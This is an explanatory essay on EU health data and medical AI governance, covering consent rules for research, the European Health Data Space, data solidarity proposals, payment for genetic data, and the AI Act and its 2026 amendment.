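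Parliament's rule had failed, but the national differences Forgó feared emerged anyway. Donnelly and McDonagh blame the GDPR for leaving the details of the research exception to the member states, and contrast Ireland with the United Kingdom, which was then still a member. Ireland made explicit consent compulsory for health research from August 2018. A researcher who wanted an exemption had to convince a state committee that the public interest in the study significantly outweighed the public interest in requiring consent. Before applying, the researcher needed an ethics committee's approval, an impact assessment and a data protection officer, however small the study. In the United Kingdom, the Medical Research Council, a public funder, advised that consent would probably not be the legal ground for using health data in research.

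If hospitals in Cork and Leeds had wanted to contribute old brain scans to the same dementia study in 2019, the Leeds hospital could probably have relied on its public research task. The Cork hospital would have had to find the patients again and ask for their consent, or go to the committee. The Irish rules did not say how to deal with patients who could no longer consent. Donnelly and McDonagh compared the Irish approach to Parliament's draft and feared that the Irish approach would exclude Ireland from European projects. Ireland relaxed the rules in 2021, including for some low-risk studies of existing patient files.

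Forgó was therefore right that national rules would diverge, though he attributed this to Parliament's version, when any rule that leaves the exception to national law will have the same effect.

### Data that nobody can find

Austria tried to make research easier by changing its laws on research and statistics in 2018 and 2021. *A national evaluation analysis and expert interview study of real-world data sources* (Mikl, Baltic and colleagues, 2024) examined how much health data researchers there could actually use. Forgó was one of its sixteen authors. They searched Austrian law, five years of medical publications, the websites of universities and professional societies, and international directories for registries, biobanks and similar collections, and added others they knew from their own work.

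They identified 104 sources and analysed 73 of them. The other 31 had appeared in publications but could no longer be found or opened online, and it was unclear whether the holders had deleted them or merely failed to describe them. Only three of the 73 had research as their main purpose, while most served epidemiology, quality control or clinical work. They then interviewed the holders of 11 sources, who rated their own collections against a checklist. One holder said they would have needed the checklist before building their registry.

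Most of these problems had little to do with consent. Austria had no central directory of registries, many registry holders had no rules on access for outsiders, and professional societies often lacked the money to maintain their collections. An exemption from consent doesn't help a researcher who doesn't know that a registry exists or whom to ask for access. Hardly any publications combined two datasets, for both legal and technical reasons. Even the legal reforms had stalled, partly because ministries had not issued the further rules the reforms required.

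Some authors worked for Roche, Amgen and Novartis, which would benefit from easier access to data, so readers should be cautious about the call for more data sharing. Those ties do not account for the 31 missing sources. The eleven self-assessments are weaker evidence, since holders may overrate their own registries.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space (EHDS), created by Regulation (EU) 2025/327, allows secondary use of health data without relying on consent. Hospitals and other holders must make listed kinds of electronic health data available. Each member state appoints at least one health data access body, a public authority that handles applications. National and EU catalogues describe the datasets. If holders keep their entries up to date, these catalogues should help with the problem Mikl and colleagues found.

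As Rak describes the procedure, a researcher applies to the access body, or in some cases to a trusted data holder, and explains the purpose and the safeguards. If the application succeeds, she receives a permit and analyses the data in a secure processing environment, a protected computer system run for such analysis. She gets anonymous data by default and pseudonymised data if the research needs them. If she only wants a figure, such as the number of patients with a certain diagnosis, she can request an anonymous statistic instead.

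The campaign group WeMove.EU attacked the Commission's original proposal because patients would have had no say over the sharing and commercial use of their records. The adopted regulation lets them opt out of secondary use at any time, without giving a reason, and change their minds later. Opting out does not affect permits already issued, and it does not prevent the use of a sister's genome, which reveals part of the same information.

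Member states may override an opt-out for certain public bodies, including for research with important reasons of public interest, if the applicant cannot obtain the data by other means in a timely and effective way. These conditions resemble the tests Forgó found unclear in 2014, and member states again decide in national law whether to use them. They may also set stricter conditions for genetic data and biobanks. Before the regulation was final, Mikl and colleagues warned that the EHDS could add national deviations and legal complexity. These two provisions make that likely for the data most important to ACGT.

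The main rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029. Genetic data and data from clinical trials follow on 26 March 2031.

Parliament's 2014 rule would have required researchers to ask patients first. Under the EHDS, a patient who doesn't want her data used has to object, which she can do only if she knows about the use. In *The Principle of Transparency in Medical Research*, Forgó and Wagner (2022) treat transparency as a fundamental feature of EU law and argue that it needs special attention when researchers analyse health records with machine learning. They write that transparency is both necessary and hard to achieve when machines make decisions or help people make them. An opt-out is much weaker if the notice mentions "research" but nobody can explain to the patient what a model will learn from her file.

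### Donating data in Smart FOX

Forgó's department is also working on Smart FOX, an Austrian project with 19 partners that is preparing a way for citizens to donate data from ELGA, the national electronic health record, to research. According to the University of Vienna's *Smart FOX*, Forgó leads the university's part, with three researchers and an administrator. They deal with data protection, intellectual property and new EU laws such as the Data Governance Act, which includes rules for organisations that collect voluntarily donated data. They also run "learning clubs" for the other partners.

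According to BBMRI.at's *New era for health data*, the project helped organise a forum in Vienna in February 2025 on how Austria should implement the EHDS. From 2029, researchers will be able to apply for the records of Austrians who have neither donated anything nor opted out. Donation may then be most useful for studies that need to stay in touch with patients, or for information that no hospital holds.

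## How should medical AI and the profits from health data be governed?

Data donation and the EHDS opt-out both leave the decision to the individual patient. Forgó also co-wrote a proposal that relies much more on collective decisions. In *Data solidarity*, a two-page comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Prainsack, El-Sayed, Forgó and colleagues (2022) argued that societies should share the benefits and costs of data use and judge each use by its public value and risk. The same five people explained the idea at length a month later in a white paper, *Data Solidarity* (2022).

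The lead author, Barbara Prainsack, is a political scientist at the University of Vienna. The white paper's definition of solidarity and its main remedy for harm come from her earlier work with others. Data solidarity is therefore not Forgó's invention, although his name is on both texts.

### Why individual control is not enough

The white paper argues that consent works badly when people have to give it several times a day, because they stop reading what they agree to. Some services also refuse anyone who does not agree. In practice the right to control one's data becomes a duty, which is hardest on people with little time or knowledge.

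Data about one person can also harm another. In the white paper's example, analysts find that people who buy sports goods online are more likely to default on their mortgages. A bank can then use this pattern against customers who were never in the dataset, and the original shoppers' consent does not protect those customers.

The authors conclude that the law should pay more attention to how data is used than to what type of data it is. This differs considerably from ACGT, where much depended on whether a record was personal or anonymous. The GDPR does not cover anonymous statistics, but an insurer could still use one to raise premiums for everyone with a certain diagnosis. The authors would keep individual control, and they still support consent for medical uses of data.

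### Four kinds of data use

According to the white paper, a data use has public value if it clearly benefits many people, society as a whole or future generations without causing anyone significant and undue harm. Benefits to disadvantaged groups count for more. The table shows what the white paper proposes in each case, with examples from the paper.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| **High public value** | Support it: a hospital reuses old urine samples, without names, to study a disease | Stop it unless the risk can fall to an acceptable level: a charity studies former members of organised crime |
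| **Low public value** | Allow it and share the profits: a clothing company tailors its advertisements | Prohibit it: a social media company encourages people who post hateful content |

According to the white paper, a valuable but risky use moves into the clothing company's category once its risks are under control. This must be a mistake, because the use would still have high public value and deserve support.

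The proposal has three "pillars": supporting good uses, preventing and repairing harm, and returning profits to the public. Support can mean money or less paperwork. The authors' main example is Findata, the Finnish authority that decides on requests for health and social data, so researchers don't have to approach every hospital separately. They criticise its long waiting times and permit fees of €250 to €3,000, and object that it treats companies and non-profit researchers alike.

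The GDPR entitles people to compensation only if someone has harmed them by breaking the regulation. Prainsack and colleagues therefore propose "harm mitigation bodies", which could also help people who cannot prove who harmed them, or who were harmed by a legal use of data. Their model is Vienna's patient advocacy office, which tries to negotiate settlements for patients who suspect a medical error and can pay up to €100,000 where malpractice is hard to prove. Harm mitigation bodies might inherit the office's problems. The Vienna medical chamber regularly refuses to give the office files, and patients in other Austrian states can get no more than €20,000.

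### Two uses of the same mammograms

Suppose a public hospital in Graz analyses 30,000 old mammograms to find out which women need an additional ultrasound, and publishes the results. The public value is high, and the risk is low if the images stay in a secure system. Under the proposal, the hospital should get support, such as free access to further data. A woman harmed by a leak could turn to a harm mitigation body.

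A company then trains a diagnostic model on the same images and charges hospitals €3 per scan. If the model finds tumours that radiologists miss and works equally well for different groups of women, its public value is also high, so it belongs in the same category as the hospital's study.

This creates a problem for the third pillar. The white paper says that a tax on data use should ideally apply only to uses without significant public value, and that research on diseases would typically be exempt. The clothing company would therefore pay, while the maker of a profitable cancer test might not. The *Lancet* comment says that some profits from data use should return to the people who made them possible, so the authors probably did not mean to exempt medical companies altogether. But the four categories do not show what such a company owes.

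The company's position also changes if it may use the images for other products, or if its model misses more tumours in some groups. The white paper discusses a real case of this kind. In 2016 DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, agreed with a London hospital trust to develop an app for acute kidney injury, and received millions of patient records. Critics feared that DeepMind would train other models on the records or that Google would link them to its own products. The white paper leaves open whether the risk outweighed the public value and calls for a more detailed assessment, which a hospital lawyer would need before signing such a contract.

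### Who would measure public value?

The Vienna researchers developed an online questionnaire for this purpose, called PLUTO. The first version, which El-Sayed and Prainsack presented in *PLUTO/PubVal* (University of Vienna, 2022), had 31 questions on the applicant, benefits, risks and safeguards. The version released in December 2023 had 21 (University of Vienna, *PLUTO*, 2023). *PLUTO* (El-Sayed, Prainsack and colleagues, 2023) includes Forgó in its suggested citation but not in its list of developers, so his part in the work was probably small.

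Anyone can fill in the questionnaire, including a company that wants a good result. In *PLUTO*, Koesten, Gyarmati and colleagues (2025) describe the tool as an aid to critical reflection. They say one of the main difficulties is turning judgements about benefit and risk into numbers. For example, someone has to decide whether slightly faster diagnoses for 10,000 patients outweigh a serious breach of privacy for ten. Choosing these weights is a political decision, though computer scientists can make them visible.

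Prainsack would involve citizens in that decision. In a 2025 interview in ICT&Health, *'My data' over 'our data.' Why do we need data solidarity?*, she proposes bodies of citizens and stakeholders to evaluate and monitor data use. All data users, public or private, would have to show that they serve public value and avoid harm. The white paper, however, proposed requiring less evidence from small organisations. That seems right, because many of the Austrian registries that Mikl and colleagues studied already lacked money, while a large technology company can easily pay someone to fill in forms.

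Other critics are more concerned about patients' say in how their data is used. *Effective Data Solidarity requires symmetry in human digital agency* (2024), by MyData, an organisation that campaigns for people's control over their data, argues that data solidarity needs individual digital agency and a "social license", meaning public acceptance as well as legal permission. This worry is reasonable, because proponents of data solidarity want to remove red tape from valuable research, and many researchers consider asking patients part of that red tape.

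The University of Cape Town's *What is Data Solidarity?* (2025) reports that Nchangwi Munung responded to a lecture by Prainsack from the perspective of African countries, discussing data sharing and corporate social responsibility. The white paper distinguishes its proposal from both, because sharing data may benefit only a company, and a company controls its own voluntary good works. It also acknowledges that digital businesses can earn a lot in African countries while paying little tax there. If a European government taxed a company for using data from a clinic in Lagos, the clinic's patients would gain nothing unless that government passed the money on.

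### Paying patients or taxing companies

In *Why paying individual people for their health data is a bad idea*, an article in *Nature Medicine*, Prainsack and Forgó (2022) argue that companies that profit from patients' data should not pay the patients for it. They expect payment to increase inequality, reduce altruism and lead people to sell their privacy. Someone behind with the rent may not be able to refuse the money, so only the wealthy would be able to afford privacy. According to the University of Vienna's summary of the article, they instead propose taxes on data and other taxes on companies, which would return some of the profits to communities.

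Genetic data strengthen their case. Relatives share much of a genome, but when one of them sells the data, only that person gets paid, whereas a tax could at least benefit the whole family.

The white paper acknowledges that such taxes would be difficult to collect. A tax on the data themselves has to specify where the data are, but the same file can be in several countries at once. To tax data use, authorities would have to detect and count each use. The paper proposes exempting individuals and small firms, and suggests spending the revenue on harm mitigation bodies. It also considers benefit-sharing agreements like those mining companies make with local communities, although it is much harder to identify a dataset's local community than a mine's.

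Koplin, Skeggs and Gyngell (2022), in *Ethics of Buying DNA*, find none of the objections to paying people for their DNA decisive. Their main argument is that payment could make genetic databases more representative. More than 75% of customers of the testing company 23andMe and 95% of participants in UK Biobank, a large British research collection, are of European ancestry. Companies could offer more to people from underrepresented groups, which might make research more useful to those groups. Payment would also make it obvious to customers that their DNA is worth money. In 2018 the drug company GlaxoSmithKline paid $300 million for the right to search 23andMe's database, which came from people who had paid to be tested.

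Koplin and colleagues take the loss of altruism seriously, because people might stop giving DNA to public programmes once it has a price, and private companies may share less with researchers and concentrate on profitable diseases. They accept solidarity as a good reason to prefer donation when all else is equal, but think solidarity matters less if payment is the only way to obtain data that research badly needs. They call for studies of whether payment drives out donation.

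They cite an estimate of about $21 for a person's genetic data, which weakens both sides' arguments. A sum that small would hardly change the distribution of wealth, but it would appeal most to people who need the money, and they cannot take their genetic data back afterwards. Paying underrepresented groups more would increase the pressure on them to sell, and these groups are often poorer. Prainsack and Forgó therefore have the better argument about a general market in health data, which they oppose. Koplin and colleagues make a good case for testing modest payments where a database lacks a particular group.

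Panagopoulos, Minssen and colleagues (2022), in *Incentivizing the sharing of healthcare data in the AI Era*, propose a collective licence modelled on music royalties. Radio stations play songs freely, and a collecting society then charges them and distributes the money to musicians. Under the proposal, AI companies would use health data freely, and an organisation representing patients would claim part of the value the data helped to create. They argue that holding data back to raise its price would backfire, because AI developers with less data produce fewer applications and so need less data in future.

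The GDPR would give patients some bargaining power, since they could refuse consent to companies that did not pay. But this works only where a company needs consent, which it will not under the EHDS, and patients cannot use the EHDS opt-out against just one company. The proposal is also closer to data solidarity than it looks. The white paper supports "data trusts" that would negotiate for their members much as unions do, and it raises the possibility of charging companies for access while giving it free to public researchers. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the money should go to individuals or to the public.

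The EHDS has not resolved this. In *Secondary use under the European Health Data Space*, an interview study, one interviewee feared that people would "pay twice", first with their data and then for expensive medicines.

### What the AI Act asks of medical AI

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by risk. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an independent body to assess that device. This covers most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. The manufacturer must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and test for accuracy and security. Hospitals' duties include following the instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee the system. AI developed solely for scientific research is exempt, so partners in projects such as AIM-SAFE can experiment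 before these duties apply.

In a second *Nature Medicine* comment, *New AI regulation in the EU seeks to reduce risk* (2024), Prainsack and Forgó argue that the Act focuses on risk without considering benefits. They warn that this could hinder new technology and still fail to protect the public.

The criticism is somewhat too broad for medical AI. Medical device law already requires manufacturers to show that the benefits to patients outweigh the risks, and the AI Act requires the European Commission to consider benefits when it adds uses to one of the Act's high-risk lists. But neither law requires an assessment of whether the public as a whole benefits. A company could train a skin cancer model on public hospitals' images and sell it at a price only private clinics can afford, and the model could still meet every requirement of both laws. A public benefit test might require an affordable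 price in return for the images. It might also justify help with the paperwork for a model that detects a rare disease and will never make much money.

Such a test would require regulators to predict benefits before anyone had used the product, and manufacturers would have a strong incentive to exaggerate them. A high score for public value should not excuse a model that misses tumours. The test would probably work better when a company applies for public data or public money than when it wants to put a safe product on the market.

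Ploug and colleagues object to risk-based rules for a different reason, and want patients to have rights that go beyond them. Such rights might matter because the Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI covers only a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and not medical devices as such. A patient whose doctor follows a model's advice against chemotherapy cannot rely on that right. Individual rights would not address Prainsack and Forgó's concern about who profits, but they could entitle that patient to an explanation, which a tax cannot do.

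### The 2026 amendment

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the AI Act. Committees of the European Parliament then tried to move medical devices from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B. The Act's duties for high-risk AI apply directly to products in Section A. For products in Section B, most of these duties apply only once lawmakers have written them into the rules for each industry.

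Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, a paper of 24 March 2026 by three academic researchers, urged Parliament to reject the move. The researchers argued that device law does not fully cover problems such as biased training data and has few rules on how hospitals use a product after buying it. They added that protection would depend on later legislation with no fixed date, and that different industries might end up with different rules. The point about hospitals is the most persuasive, because a good model can still do harm if doctors do not know when to distrust it. Parliament voted for the move on 26 March, according to the Portuguese institute IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*.

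The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. It did postpone the high-risk duties for medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 according to FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation. A model already on sale by then can stay on the market without meeting the duties until its design changes significantly, which gives manufacturers a reason to delay improvements.

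The regulation also lets the Commission limit duties that device law already covers equally well, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. This power covers most of the manufacturer's duties but not the article on the duties of hospitals and other users, so the rules that most worried Health Action International are unlikely to be weakened this way. The duty to train staff is now weaker, because hospitals must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

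Another change should help patients for whom a model works poorly. Hospitals that use high-risk AI may now, as an exception, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.

Medical devices might be moved out of Section A of the AI Act's first annex. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), a separate plan to simplify device law, would also amend that annex. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), the proposal would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI.

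### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets developers test a new technology for a limited time under the supervision of a public authority. Forgó, Johnson and colleagues (2023) discuss sandboxes in *Big Data, AI, and Health Data*, which examines how data protection law affects medical AI and patients' rights. They cover those in the Commission's 2021 draft AI Act and the one Moscow introduced in July 2020. For the United Kingdom, they look at the government's plans for health data after Brexit and at the work of private research organisations such as DeepMind.

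The comparison is useful because a sandbox can either help a developer comply with the law or suspend some of the law for the developer's benefit. Sandboxes under the AI Act mostly help developers comply. The developer and the authority agree on a plan with safeguards, and data protection authorities must take part if the trial uses personal data. Each member state must have at least one sandbox running, alone or with other states, by 2 August 2027.

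The Act does relax one rule by letting developers in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose if they are building AI that serves a substantial public interest, such as detecting or treating disease. They must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment, and delete them afterwards. The company with the mammogram model could apply on this basis, but would have to demonstrate a public interest before it received any images.
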